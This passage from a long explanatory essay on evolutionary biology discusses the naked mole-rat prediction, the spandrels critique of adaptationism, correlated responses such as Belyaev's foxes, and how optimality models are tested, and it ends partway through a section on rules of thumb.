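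Some theorists still want to replace inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which doesn't subtract the offspring an individual has because others helped it. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that the folk version can't by itself predict the direction of selection, and that where it seemed to, two errors had cancelled out. Neither definition changes the findings about ants, and the sex-ratio evidence remains some of the strongest for kin selection.

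### The mammal that Richard Alexander described

Richard Alexander, who with Sherman had criticized Trivers and Hare's conclusions, thought that kin selection theorists paid too much attention to relatedness. According to Gadagkar (2021), in *The Unlikely Stardom of the Naked Mole Rat*, Alexander argued in 1974 that ecological conditions mattered greatly, especially protected nests where parents could manipulate their offspring into becoming sterile helpers. Critics replied that birds and mammals also care for their young, yet none was known to be eusocial. Alexander responded by working out what a eusocial vertebrate would be like.

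Stanton Braude describes Alexander's reasoning in the National Center for Science Education's *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality* (1997). Alexander started from termites that live inside logs, where they have a safe nest that can expand and plenty of food within reach. Few logs could hold a colony of vertebrates, so a eusocial vertebrate should live underground, and was probably a rodent. It should eat large roots and tubers, which are common in tropical regions with a dry season. Hard clay would keep out digging predators, and a few defenders should be able to stop the others, such as snakes, at the risk of their lives. These conditions suggested the open woodland or scrub of Africa.

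Alexander presented this description in lectures at seven American universities in 1975 and 1976. At the last lecture Braude lists, in Flagstaff, Arizona, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him that the description perfectly fit the naked mole-rat and suggested that he contact Jennifer Jarvis, who had studied the animal's ecology and physiology. Nobody yet knew how its colonies were organized. Jarvis reported in 1981 that naked mole-rats are eusocial.

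Alexander didn't yet know about the mole-rat's social life, so he couldn't have adjusted his reasoning to fit it, which makes the case more impressive than most in behavioural ecology. But zoologists already knew the animal and its habitat, and Alexander had described what a eusocial mammal would be like if one existed, without forecasting that one did. Several of the 12 features Braude lists follow from the animal being a burrowing tuber-eater in a seasonal climate, so they aren't 12 independent successes. The description also included no number that could have been wrong, and we can't tell from a single species how many other burrowing rodents fit the description without being eusocial.

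The success supports Alexander's view that a safe, expandable nest near plentiful food makes it worthwhile for offspring to stay. This view is compatible with Hamilton's rule, because such a nest raises the benefit of helping and lowers its cost. The success doesn't support the haplodiploidy hypothesis, since mole-rats aren't haplodiploid and Alexander's reasoning didn't use the 3/4 relatedness between sisters.

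## What did the spandrels critique attack, and what survived it?

Alexander worked out what selection would favour and described an animal that turned out to exist. But the same kind of reasoning can produce a convincing explanation for a trait that selection never favoured. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that English and American biologists routinely made this mistake, treating nearly every feature of an organism as the best available solution to some problem. The title refers to Dr Pangloss, a character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that noses exist to carry spectacles.

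Gould, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, describes the target of the critique as the idea that selection accounts for everything in the form of organisms. He and Lewontin still considered natural selection the most important mechanism of evolution. George Williams had already urged caution in 1966, when he wrote that biologists should not call a trait an adaptation unless they had to. According to *The Elephant and the Spandrel*, both supporters and opponents of group selection recognized the power of Williams's argument, while the merits of the 1979 spandrels paper are still in dispute.

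### Mosaics and tiny arms

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. Anyone who puts a round dome on four arches gets these spaces, with or without mosaics. At St Mark's, each of the four spandrels has a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man pouring water from a pitcher in the narrow part below. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces to hold them.

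In their view, biologists make the visitor's mistake in two steps. First, they divide an organism into traits and propose a function for each one. Then, if a trait seems badly designed for its function, they call it a compromise with the needs of some other trait. Since they assume that the compromise is the best possible, they never treat bad design as evidence against selection.

The first step, dividing an organism into traits, can go wrong before anyone proposes a function. The human chin looks like a trait, but Gould and Lewontin describe it as the product of two regions of the jaw that grow differently. It may therefore have no function of its own, like the triangular spaces between arches.

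Gould and Lewontin also accused biologists of confusing a trait's current use with its origin. A label in a Boston museum suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to help it stand up. The dinosaur probably did use them for something, but its ancestors had longer front legs, so biologists need to explain why they shrank. They may have shrunk as a side effect of changes in growth that enlarged the head and hind legs.

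### The stuffed bluebird

"The Spandrels of San Marco" takes its example of an untested story from an experiment that David Barash published in 1976. Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident males were away. He did this once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. At first the returning males attacked the model and, less often, their mates. Later they attacked the model less and almost stopped attacking the females. Barash concluded that males are most aggressive when a rival could still father the chicks.

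Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have learned that the stuffed bird was harmless. Barash could have tested this by showing some males the model for the first time after the eggs were laid. When other researchers repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. The researchers suggested that replacement females were scarcer in this species, so a male that drove his mate away would have more trouble replacing her. They concluded that both studies agreed with evolutionary theory.

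A theory that can explain both attacks on females and their absence gains little support from either. Modellers had the same freedom when they defended Lack's clutch-size hypothesis by adding a disadvantage that nobody had measured.

### Other ways to get a trait

The paper lists several processes, including genetic drift, that biologists should consider besides direct selection for a trait. Type A in the first section started at 1% of the population, but a new mutation starts as a single copy, and chance usually eliminates it before selection can do much. Gould and Lewontin give the probability that a mutation spreads as about 2s, where s is its fitness advantage, so about nine in ten mutations with type A's 5% advantage disappear.

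Drift can also spread a harmful version of a gene through a whole population. This happens often when N × s is about 1 or less, where N is the population size and s is now the harm to fitness. In a population of 100, drift can often override selection against a version that lowers fitness by 1%.

An organism's development and ancestry also limit which variants can arise. Humans are not very well designed for standing upright, because much of our body plan evolved in animals that walked on four legs.

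Sometimes selection favours a result that organisms can reach in several ways. West Indian land snails of the genus *Cerion* almost always have white, thick, squat shells on windy, rocky coasts. They can develop white shells in two ways, thick ones in two and squat ones in three, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. An optimality model might predict this type of shell, but not which of the 12 combinations a particular population will have.

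Finally, organisms can find a use for something that already exists for another reason. Many clams have V-shaped patterns in their shells, but often no other animal can see them because the clam lives buried in sediment or has an opaque outer layer. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher argued that the patterns come from the way the shell grows and mostly have no function. But in one species the pattern consists of translucent triangles, which let light through to algae living underneath. That use doesn't explain why so many other clams have the pattern.

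But the distinction between use and origin has limits. Gould and Elisabeth Vrba later argued that a trait is an adaptation only for the purpose for which selection first favoured it. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, ask why the first purpose should have this special status. The use of feathers in flight came later, but it helps explain why there are so many feathers today as much as their first use does. Optimality models of behaviour usually concern what selection maintains now, so a mistake about a trait's origin affects them less than it affects a story about dinosaur arms.

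### Selection for size, selection of colour

In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober introduced a distinction that clarifies the problem of by-products. He illustrated it with a toy, a closed tube containing balls of different sizes. Discs with holes divide the tube into levels, and the holes get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level. All the smallest balls are green, so the green balls end up at the bottom.

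Sober describes a toy that sorts balls by size, in which all the smallest balls are green. He says that there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because only size affects whether a ball fits through a hole. Someone who saw only the sorted balls couldn't tell whether the toy sorts by size or by colour, so they couldn't predict whether a small red ball would fall through.

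Traits of organisms can be linked like size and colour in the toy. One gene may affect several traits, or two genes may be so close together on a chromosome that offspring usually inherit both. Selection on one trait then also changes the other, which biologists call a correlated response. Suppose breeders select for trait X, choosing parents that are on average i standard deviations above the mean. If h² is a trait's heritability and r is the genetic correlation between X and Y, the changes per generation, in standard deviations, are:

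change in X = i × h_X²

change in Y = i × h_X × h_Y × r.

Suppose the selection intensity on X (i) is 1, both heritabilities are 0.36, and the genetic correlation between X and Y (r) is 0.5. Then X changes by 0.36 standard deviations per generation and Y by 0.18. If these values stay the same for ten generations, Y shifts by 1.8 standard deviations, even though selection acted only on X.

Gould and Lewontin cite experiments in which selecting mice for body size alone also changed the size of their brains. The relationship between brain and body weight had a slope of 0.35 on a logarithmic scale, so doubling body weight makes the brain about 27% heavier. Adults within a warm-blooded species often show a similar relationship. Gould and Lewontin conclude that the pattern within species probably needs no selective explanation of its own, and admit that one of them had previously tried to provide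 one.

### The tame foxes

The most famous example of a correlated response comes from an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. He wanted to know whether selection for tameness could produce other traits that Darwin had noticed in domestic animals. He started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms, and bred from those that showed the least fear when someone put a hand into their cage. By the usual account, within about ten generations he had foxes that sought human attention, and some had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

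Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, collected the published frequencies of these traits.

| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Most of the tame foxes had none of these traits, and floppy ears were almost as rare among them as among unselected foxes.

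Some of the traits also predated the experiment. Lord and colleagues traced the foxes' ancestors to farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the 1880s and deliberately selected for white markings. Some Canadian farm foxes had floppy ears as adults. The foxes were already unusually friendly, and a 1922 photograph shows the fur promoter Leo Frank holding one in his arms.

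This history shows that Belyaev's selection didn't create spots or floppy ears, but selection could still have made them more common as a correlated response. A rise in white spotting from 1% to 12% would be an example. The bigger problem is that both populations were small and descended from few founders, so drift alone could have caused the difference. It would help to know whether the tamest foxes within the selected population were also the most likely to have spots, but Lord and colleagues found no data on this. In rats selected for tameness, white spots and tameness were not inherited together.

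Curled tails don't appear in the Canadian records, so they are a better candidate for a correlated response. But foxes raise their tails when excited, so a curled tail may just show the animal's mood.

The criticism is itself disputed. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but calls the criteria for a domestication trait too restrictive. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, also found the evaluation inadequate. The fox experiment remains good evidence that selection can quickly change behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence that selection for tameness produces spots and floppy ears. The mice show more clearly that selection on one trait can change another.

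### Does a model test optimality?

Maynard Smith made an important reply before the 1979 paper, in a 1978 review that responded to earlier articles by Lewontin. He said the most damaging criticism was that optimality models are difficult to test. He answered that researchers assume that nature optimizes, and use the models to test specific hypotheses about the available strategies, the currency and heredity. Geoff Parker and Maynard Smith made the same argument in 1990, writing that the models are used to improve our understanding of adaptations rather than to show that selection produces optimal solutions.

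The dung-fly model is a counterexample to the charge that optimality models can't fail. It failed for very small males, and researchers replaced its assumption about sperm with one they had checked separately.

But it doesn't answer the charge that biologists ignore other kinds of explanation. A modeller who always assumes optimality will respond to a failed prediction by changing the currency or the constraints, and may never consider that the trait is a by-product. The bluebird researchers did much the same when they suggested that females were scarce.

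### In defence of asking what things are for

Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, defended the search for functions because it leads to discoveries. Asking why veins have valves helped William Harvey discover the circulation of the blood. Mayr also saw nothing wrong with trying another explanation when one fails. Researchers studying how birds navigate, for example, investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell, among other possibilities.

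This is a good answer to the complaint about replacing failed stories, provided researchers test each new story. Mayr agreed that the attack on unsupported stories was fully justified. As an example of better practice, he noted that unrelated fleas living on the same kind of host tend to evolve similar bristles, which suit the host's hair. The match is so reliable that a specialist can examine a new flea species and correctly describe some features of its host.

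Mayr's advice about chance is less convincing. He argued that nobody can prove that a trait arose by chance, so biologists should turn to chance only after every attempt to find an advantage has failed. But biologists can always think of another possible advantage, so the search has no clear stopping point.

He also replied that the alternatives in the 1979 paper all ultimately depend on natural selection. Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, calls this reply both "entirely sensible" and "quite outrageous". Selection is involved in most of the alternatives, but it may act on a different trait from the one being explained. In Sober's toy, the green balls are at the bottom because of selection for small size, so a researcher looking for the advantage of being green would never find one.

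### Limits or rivals?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett challenged both the architecture and the biology in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He noted that the surfaces in St Mark's are properly called pendentives, and Steadman makes the same point in *The spandrels of San Marco or rather the pendentives*. Dennett also pointed out that builders had other ways to fill the corners under a dome, and suggested that they chose pendentives because these suited the mosaics. This weakens the example, but the builders still had to fill the corners somehow.

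Dennett's more general reply was that constraints limit what selection can achieve and are not rival explanations. In his view, a good adaptationist already looks for them, often by noticing where an organism falls short of the best design. He was right that optimality models don't ignore constraints. The vole model in the first section, for example, included a limit of ten hours of feeding a day.

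Whether a constraint limits selection or competes with it as an explanation depends partly on the question. Novick distinguishes between why a trait evolved rather than other available variants and why it evolved rather than variants that never arose. Selection may explain the first, but it can't explain the second. In an example she takes from the philosopher Tim Lewens, an animal runs on its hind legs and would do best with long hind legs and short front ones. If the two pairs can only grow longer together, selection for speed will also give it long front legs. An optimality model can predict this correctly only if someone has already studied how the legs develop.

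Dennett's reply works less well for drift. Drift can eliminate a better variant after it has arisen, so it can affect the outcome even when the modeller has listed the options correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides are partly right. Every hypothesis about selection has to assume some constraints, but the correct explanation of some traits may not include selection for them at all.

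### What biologists do differently

For a while the criticism made "adaptation" an awkward word. *How much biology is in the product?* repeats a story about a speaker in the early 1980s who said "banana" instead. Twenty years after the critique, Pigliucci and Kaplan wrote that it had made biologists more careful about inventing stories based on selection. Biologists also gained better ways to test such stories, though not all of these methods came from the debate.

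One method is to measure selection on several traits at once. In 1983 Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to use this to separate selection for a trait from selection of whatever accompanies it. Suppose that larger sheep survive better and also have longer horns, with a correlation of 0.6 between size and horn length. If survival rises by 0.3 units for each standard deviation of size, and horns have no effect, a regression on horn length alone will still show survival rising by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 units for each standard deviation of horn length. A regression that includes both traits correctly estimates the effect of horns as zero. But it can't correct for traits nobody measured, and it fails if the traits always occur together, as smallness and greenness do in the toy.

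Comparisons between species have improved too. Suppose ten desert species have large ears and ten forest species have small ones. If all the desert species inherited their ears from one ancestor, large ears may have evolved only once, so the 20 species don't count as 20 separate pieces of evidence that large ears help in deserts. Since the 1980s, biologists have used family trees to correct for shared ancestry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the method mainly to a separate debate about how to classify species.

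Genetic data let researchers test for selection by comparing what they find with what random drift alone would produce, a baseline Mayr's approach lacked. The McDonald–Kreitman test, published in 1991, does this by comparing DNA changes that alter a protein with "silent" ones that don't. Suppose a gene has 40 silent differences within a species and 80 between that species and a relative. If it also has 10 protein-changing differences within the species, drift alone should produce about 20 between the two species, the same two-to-one ratio. If researchers find 50, selection probably spread about 30 of them. The test can show that selection acted on a gene, but not which trait it favoured.

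Biologists now also propose spandrels as specific hypotheses. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a model in which large human brains evolved as a by-product of selection for more mature ovarian follicles. In the model, large brains were useful at first but eventually became slightly harmful. Confirming this result would require measurements of real selection.

Biologists still disagree about how much reform their field needs. Welch (2016), in *What's wrong with evolutionary biology?*, argues that critics often misunderstand behavioural ecology, which deliberately describes only part of the evolutionary process to study function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, notes that researchers still claim that traits are optimal without specifying a single alternative hypothesis.

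*Towards a Better Understanding of Adaptation*, Edelaar, Dingemanse and colleagues' report on a February 2025 meeting in Hannover, describes four ways organisms can come to fit their surroundings. Selection can remove the individuals that fit badly, or individuals can change their own traits, move somewhere that suits them or alter the place where they live. All four can produce the same match, so a good fit alone doesn't show that selection caused it. Gould and Lewontin had made the same point in 1979, using corals that grow into different shapes depending on the current.

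## What does a successful optimality model prove?

If an optimality model makes a precise prediction and the animals match it without anyone adjusting the assumptions afterwards, that is good evidence that selection shaped that trait. It is much weaker evidence about other traits, and weaker still for the general claim that selection explains most traits. People easily confuse these claims, partly because "adaptationism" refers to several different views.

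### Three kinds of adaptationism

Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates three views:

- Empirical adaptationism is a claim about nature. Selection is powerful and widespread and faces few constraints, so biologists can largely predict the outcome of evolution from selection alone.
- Explanatory adaptationism is a claim about which questions matter. The apparent design of organisms is the central puzzle of biology, and selection solves it.
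- Methodological adaptationism is advice to researchers. The best way to study an organism is to start by looking for adaptations.

None of these views implies another. Godfrey-Smith thinks that Richard Dawkins holds the explanatory view without the empirical one. According to Motoo Kimura's neutral theory, most genetic variation at the molecular level comes from mutation and drift. This would refute the empirical view for molecules, but it is compatible with Dawkins's view, because nobody thinks that neutral changes produced the eye. A biologist could also follow the methodological advice while believing that constraints are common. Constraints are hard to spot directly, and a gap between the best possible trait and the actual one may show where to look for them.

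A close match between wasp sex ratios and Hamilton's formula adds a little support to empirical adaptationism. It has no bearing on whether design is biology's most important question, which Godfrey-Smith regards as more philosophical than biological. The methodological advice to look for adaptations can be justified by the discoveries it leads to, even if many of the models are wrong.

Novick accepts that the three views are logically independent but argues that the usual defences of the other two rely on the explanatory one. In her view, someone who calls selection a sufficient explanation of a trait has already decided that the questions that matter are the ones we can answer by citing selection. This is less of a problem for someone who only wants to predict which trait will evolve, though they still have to know which variants are available.

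### Three claims about one trait

Orzack and Sober proposed a way to test empirical adaptationism. For any trait, they distinguish three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- U: selection played some role in its evolution.
- I: selection was an important cause of its evolution.
- O: selection is a sufficient explanation of its evolution, and the trait is locally optimal, meaning the best of the alternatives open to that population.

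Drift shows how the claims differ. Suppose one version of a gene has a fitness advantage of s in a population of effective size N. If 2Ns is far below 1, drift outweighs selection, so U is true but I is false. This happens when N = 1,000 and s = 0.00001, which makes 2Ns 0.02. If 2Ns is about 1, selection and drift both matter, so I is true but O is false. In the sickle-cell case, I is also true and O false, but the reason is that the fittest type doesn't breed true.

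To test O, a biologist uses what Orzack and Sober call a "censored" model, which leaves out every evolutionary force except selection. O holds if adding drift, migration, mutation or genetic details couldn't significantly improve the model's predictions. The model can still include general limits on what the organism could be, so the absence of elephants that escape predators by flying doesn't count against the optimality of elephants' behaviour.

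### Fit and individual differences

The test has two parts. In one, the researcher compares the model's numbers with the data, using a standard of fit set beforehand. Without such a standard, opinions about the fit can differ wildly. Orzack and Sober collected several verdicts on the sex ratios that John Werren published for *Nasonia* in 1980. One book praised the "incredible precision" of the match, while another author saw "a great deal of scatter".

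Researchers also have to compare individuals. An optimality model predicts what each animal should do, so they need to measure each one repeatedly and check that the model fits them all equally well.

The invented data below show why. Two mothers share each patch, so Hamilton's simple formula predicts 25% sons. Each mother has laid 100 eggs over several broods.

| Mother | Sons, population 1 | Sons, population 2 | Sons of her daughters, population 2 |
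|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 10% | 11% |
| B | 27% | 20% | 19% |
| C | 23% | 30% | 31% |
| D | 28% | 40% | 39% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Both averages match the prediction exactly. In population 1, the mothers' sex ratios vary no more than expected by chance. If every egg had a 25% chance of becoming a son, about 95% of mothers would have between 17% and 33% sons. In population 2, the sex ratios vary more, and daughters produce sex ratios similar to their mothers'. By Hamilton's equation, if a mother's rival has 25% sons, the mother's fitness is about 9% lower with 10% sons than with 25%, and about 5% lower with 40%.

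Selection should have removed these tendencies. Perhaps the genetics of the trait prevented this, or selection acts on a combination of traits that the model leaves out. If larger samples showed the same patterns, it would be reasonable to accept O for population 1, but only I for population 2.

Godfrey-Smith is less strict than Orzack and Sober about differences between individuals. In the Hawk–Dove game, for example, 40% of the animals might always play Hawk while the rest never do. Orzack and Sober would not call the individuals optimal, but Godfrey-Smith doesn't count this against empirical adaptationism, because selection can produce such a mixture. Whether the difference matters to a forecaster depends on what they are predicting. The model would correctly predict how often the population attacks, but a forecaster who expected each animal to attack in 40% of its contests would be wrong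 about all of them.

Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only two sets that included both parts of the test. The digger wasps of New Hampshire passed, because the population matched the prediction and individual females didn't differ significantly in how often they dug. *Nasonia* failed. Most of the 12 strains compared, each descended from a single female, followed the predicted trend, but none matched the predicted numbers closely enough, and the strains differed from each other. Orzack and Sober concluded that I was true of *Nasonia* sex ratios but O was not.

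The digger wasp model's pass is less secure than it looks, because modest differences between wasps would be hard to detect. A female typically makes about 12 of these decisions in her life, so chance alone can shift her observed share of digging by nearly 30 percentage points either way. Orzack and Sober warn that studying too few individuals makes a model more likely to pass.

A trait may also lack variation because selection removed the inferior types, or because there was never any genetic variation for selection to act on. Orzack and Sober thought it reasonable to accept O for the human sex ratio, partly because comparisons of families had found no genetic variation in it. Zietsch and colleagues later used the same lack of variation to argue against Fisher's explanation.

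### The tally and its critics

Testing a single trait can't settle a claim about most traits, so Orzack and Sober suggested keeping a tally. If 45 out of 50 properly tested traits were locally optimal, they would accept adaptationism for traits above the molecular level. They thought biologists might finish the tally in ten years. Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, notes that 28 years later nobody had done so.

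Brandon and Rausher (2017) call both the hypothesis and the test "seriously flawed" in *Testing Adaptationism*, a reply first published in 1996. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that local optimality is a separate claim from the importance of selection, so biologists shouldn't use optimality models to test how important selection is. The sickle-cell case supports them, because selection is important there (I is true) but the outcome isn't locally optimal (O is false).

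They also argued that the test favours adaptationism, because a selection-only model can pass even if a drift-only model would fit just as well. Orzack and Sober had written that researchers need more data when rival explanations do equally well, but they hadn't made this part of the test. Godfrey-Smith agrees with the objection and proposes comparing models of similar complexity. One model might describe selection in detail, another might describe drift in detail, and a third might include a little of each. Empirical adaptationism would be supported if the selection models fitted best in most cases. The models should be similarly complex because a model with more adjustable parts usually fits better, even when the extra parts are wrong.

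Another problem is deciding when the model should start. Suppose a population has three variants, and chance eliminates the fittest while it is still rare. Selection then spreads the second-best. Selection alone explains this outcome if the model starts after the loss, but an earlier start also requires drift. According to Zhang, Brandon and Rausher propose starting when all the relevant variants exist. Zhang replies that the results would then cover periods too different to be sensibly added up. For example, the tally would count one trait for a laboratory population of bacteria that evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen around 2003, and one for the coelacanth, a deep-sea fish that may have been adapting its vision to dim light for 200 million years.

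Edward Herre, Carlos Machado and Stuart West, who studied fig wasps, argued that researchers can't interpret a fit or a misfit without also testing the model's assumptions, according to Millstein's *Adaptationism and Optimality*, a review of the 2001 book of that name. For example, two errors can cancel out. Suppose two mothers in a fig laid 25% sons, when the theory predicts 21.4%, but sons died as larvae at a higher rate than daughters. A researcher who counted only the surviving adults might then report a perfect match.

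### Which traits do researchers test?

The tally also needs a fair sample of traits. Zhang argues that biologists can't draw one at random, because there is no agreed list of traits to draw from. They would have to decide whether the eyes of different species are one trait or many, and they couldn't sample a feature that no biologist has yet identified as a trait.

Using the traits biologists have already studied doesn't solve this, because biologists didn't choose those traits at random. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 traits are locally optimal, and researchers study half of these because they look well designed, but only 5% of the other 700. They will have studied 150 optimal traits and 35 others, so 81% of their models will succeed even though only 30% of the traits are optimal. Funding for research on drift and constraints could bias the sample in the opposite direction.

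Zhang concludes that biologists should drop the general question and ask how evolutionary factors interact. This is sensible advice for explaining particular traits. But someone predicting a trait that nobody has studied would want to know how often optimality predictions succeed, and there is no reliable figure without a fair sample.

### Strong and weak uses

Most biologists who build optimality models aren't trying to show that selection was the only important influence on a trait. Potochnik (2008), in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, distinguishes a strong use, in which the model includes every important influence on the trait, from a weak use, in which it describes only selection's contribution. The strong use requires an exact match with the data, while the weak use allows a moderate mismatch because drift, genetics or a lack of time may keep the trait away from the predicted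 value.

Potochnik thinks that how biologists test their models shows which use they intend. They put most of their effort into checking the parts of the model, such as how the trait affects fitness. Geoff Parker, for example, studied how long male dung flies wait at a cowpat before moving on. He measured how often females arrived at pats of different ages and how long males took to find a new pat. He found that, given the males' actual spread of waiting times, long and short stays offered the same chance of mating.

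A model can be useful in this way even when its predictions are wrong. Steven Orzack found that *Nasonia* mothers on hosts already used by another female departed widely from Werren's predictions. He suggested that a mother detects a chemical trace of the previous female and responds imprecisely. A small first brood would leave a weak trace, so the next mother would often miss it and lay mostly daughters. The mismatch led him to this hypothesis about what the wasps can sense, which still needed testing.

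Potochnik imagines that running on two legs would be better for kangaroos than hopping, but that every intermediate gait would be worse. Under a weak use, a model that predicts running would be right that running is better, but it would be useless for forecasting how kangaroos will move. A weak use also allows for influences other than selection, which makes it harder to say when a model has failed, so independent checks on the model's assumptions become more important.

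*Optimality Explanations*, a philosophy paper, argues that optimality models explain a trait by representing constraints and trade-offs, and the equilibrium they lead to. It rejects the idea that these models are causal accounts with the other causes left out.

According to Potochnik, even widespread success in the weak use would show only that selection often plays some role (claim U). Biologists can therefore be right to keep using optimality models even if empirical adaptationism is false.

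### How much a fit is worth

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observations if the hypothesis is true. Dividing one hypothesis's likelihood by another's shows how strongly the observations favour the first over the second. Millstein reports that David Baum and Michael Donoghue proposed testing adaptive explanations this way, by comparing how likely a trait would be to evolve with and without selection for its supposed role.

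Suppose a selection model predicts that 25% of offspring will be sons. If the model is right, the measured figure has a 90% chance of falling between 23% and 27%. Under a rival hypothesis, selection has no influence and every whole percentage from 1 to 100 is equally likely. The table compares this model with two others whose predictions also came true.

| Prediction | Probability if the model is right | Probability under the rival | Ratio |
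|---|---|---|---|
| 23% to 27% sons | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 |
| 50% sons or fewer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 23% to 27%, after choosing one of ten values for an unmeasured cost | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.8 |

The precise prediction gets ten times as much support as the directional one, because such a result would rarely occur by chance under the rival hypothesis. In the last row, the model includes a cost that nobody has measured. The cost could take ten equally plausible values, each predicting a different range, and the modeller picks the one that fits. Without seeing the data, the modeller would have had a one in ten chance of picking that value, so the model's likelihood is about a tenth of 0.90. If someone measures the cost first and finds that value, the ratio goes back up to 18.

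Suppose a biologist initially gave the selection model a one in ten chance of being right and the rival nine in ten. A ratio of 18 raises the model's chance to two in three, while a ratio of 1.8 raises it only to one in six.

The likelihood ratio also depends on which rival explanation the model is compared with. Fisher's argument and fair segregation of the sex chromosomes both predict about 50% sons in a mammal, so even a very precise match barely favours one over the other. Greeff and Newman compared two optimality models in fig wasps, so the large difference in likelihood between them doesn't favour selection over a non-selective explanation.

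### From tested traits to untested ones

A model's success in one case best supports predictions about other cases when they all belong to a narrow class whose members have a reason to be alike. Zhang is sceptical of claims that cover all traits but accepts some narrower ones, such as Allen's rule, which says that warm-blooded animals in cooler climates tend to have shorter ears, tails and bills. The rule has many exceptions, but it covers only a few traits, and there is reason to expect it because shorter extremities lose less heat.

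Biologists can check how widely a result applies by comparing species. Suppose species A is more closely related to B but lives more like C. Godfrey-Smith suggests asking whether A's version of a trait is more like B's or C's. If species in A's position usually resemble the one that lives like them, biologists have some reason to predict that trait from an animal's way of life. The answer may be different for another trait.

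The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Jon Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith that adaptationism may be appropriate for small differences between existing forms but not for the whole range of conceivable ones. Populations may be close to the best of the nearby options, while constraints often explain why whole groups of possible forms don't exist. Successfully predicting how many sons a wasp has is therefore poor evidence that biologists could predict its body plan.

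Populations may also need time and a stable environment to reach an optimum. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman's models suggest that populations often miss the optimum while their set of genotypes is fixed, but tend to reach it in the long run as mutations add new ones. Millstein points out that these models assume a constant environment, which may be unusual in nature.

An optimality model that correctly predicts a trait under simple conditions may fail to predict the same trait under more complicated ones. Greeff, Mnguni and Warren (2025), in *Historical constraints and heterospecific interference lead to maladaptive sex ratio changes*, note that researchers usually test sex ratios in oversimplified settings. In the fig wasp they studied, interference from another species led to sex ratio changes that reduced fitness.

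A biologist could predict the sex ratio of an unstudied fig wasp fairly well. She could expect a higher proportion of sons in figs with more mothers. When several mothers share a fig, she should also expect fewer sons than the formula predicts, because Greeff and Kjellberg report that this is typical. These findings would barely help her predict the length of the wasp's antennae.

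## Do organisms pursue fitness, or only what used to produce it?

A fig wasp's sex ratio is fairly predictable partly because the figs wasps enter today are much like those their ancestors entered. Most of the successful predictions so far also concern conditions similar to those the animals' ancestors faced. Birds have long had to choose between prey, and dung flies have long competed for females at cowpats. An animal that does what selection favours in familiar conditions may be tracking its fitness in some way, or it may be following a rule that has usually worked. To find out which, we have to see what it does in conditions its ancestors never met.

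### Why an animal does something, and how

In 1961 Ernst Mayr distinguished ultimate causes of behaviour from proximate ones. He asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had flown south on a particular night in August. The ultimate cause was past selection. Warblers eat insects, and the birds that stayed for the winter starved. The proximate causes acted within the bird's own life. Shortening days had made it ready to migrate, and cold air arrived that night.

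In 1963 Nikolaas Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, divided the subject into four questions: what a behaviour is for, how it evolved, what triggers it and how it develops as the animal grows up. Optimality models deal with the first question, and biologists can learn very little from a successful one about what triggers the behaviour.

Animals often can't respond to fitness directly. A warbler can respond to day length instead of winter itself, as long as day length reliably predicts winter. *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* explains that a migratory bird choosing a nest site can't observe how many young it will raise there, so it has to use indirect cues, such as vegetation, food and the presence of other birds. *Nasonia* mothers similarly respond to the eggs already on a pupa rather than to the number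 of rivals in the patch.

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides think many biologists confuse the two kinds of cause. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they call it a "seductive error" to infer that organisms seek fitness from the fact that selection favours it. In their view, an animal's behaviour suits its present conditions only as far as those conditions happen to resemble past ones.

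### Two rules that look the same

Biologists use the term "rule of thumb" for a simple rule that works well in an animal's usual surroundings. Very different rules can produce the same behaviour in those surroundings.

In the earlier example of the marginal value theorem, patches are four minutes apart and an animal finds 10√t items in t minutes on a patch, so it does best to leave after four minutes, with 20 items. Suppose one animal follows the rule "leave after four minutes" and another follows the rule "leave after 20 items". Both animals behave as the theorem predicts, so selection favours neither.

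If both animals move to a habitat where every patch yields half as much, or 5√t items, the best time to leave is still after four minutes, because the change halves the rate of gain for every possible length of stay.

| Rule | Usual patches | Patches half as rich |
|---|---|---|
| Leave after 4 minutes | 4 minutes, 2.50 items per minute overall | 4 minutes, 1.25 items per minute overall |
| Leave after 20 items | 4 minutes, 2.50 items per minute overall | 16 minutes, 1.00 item per minute overall |

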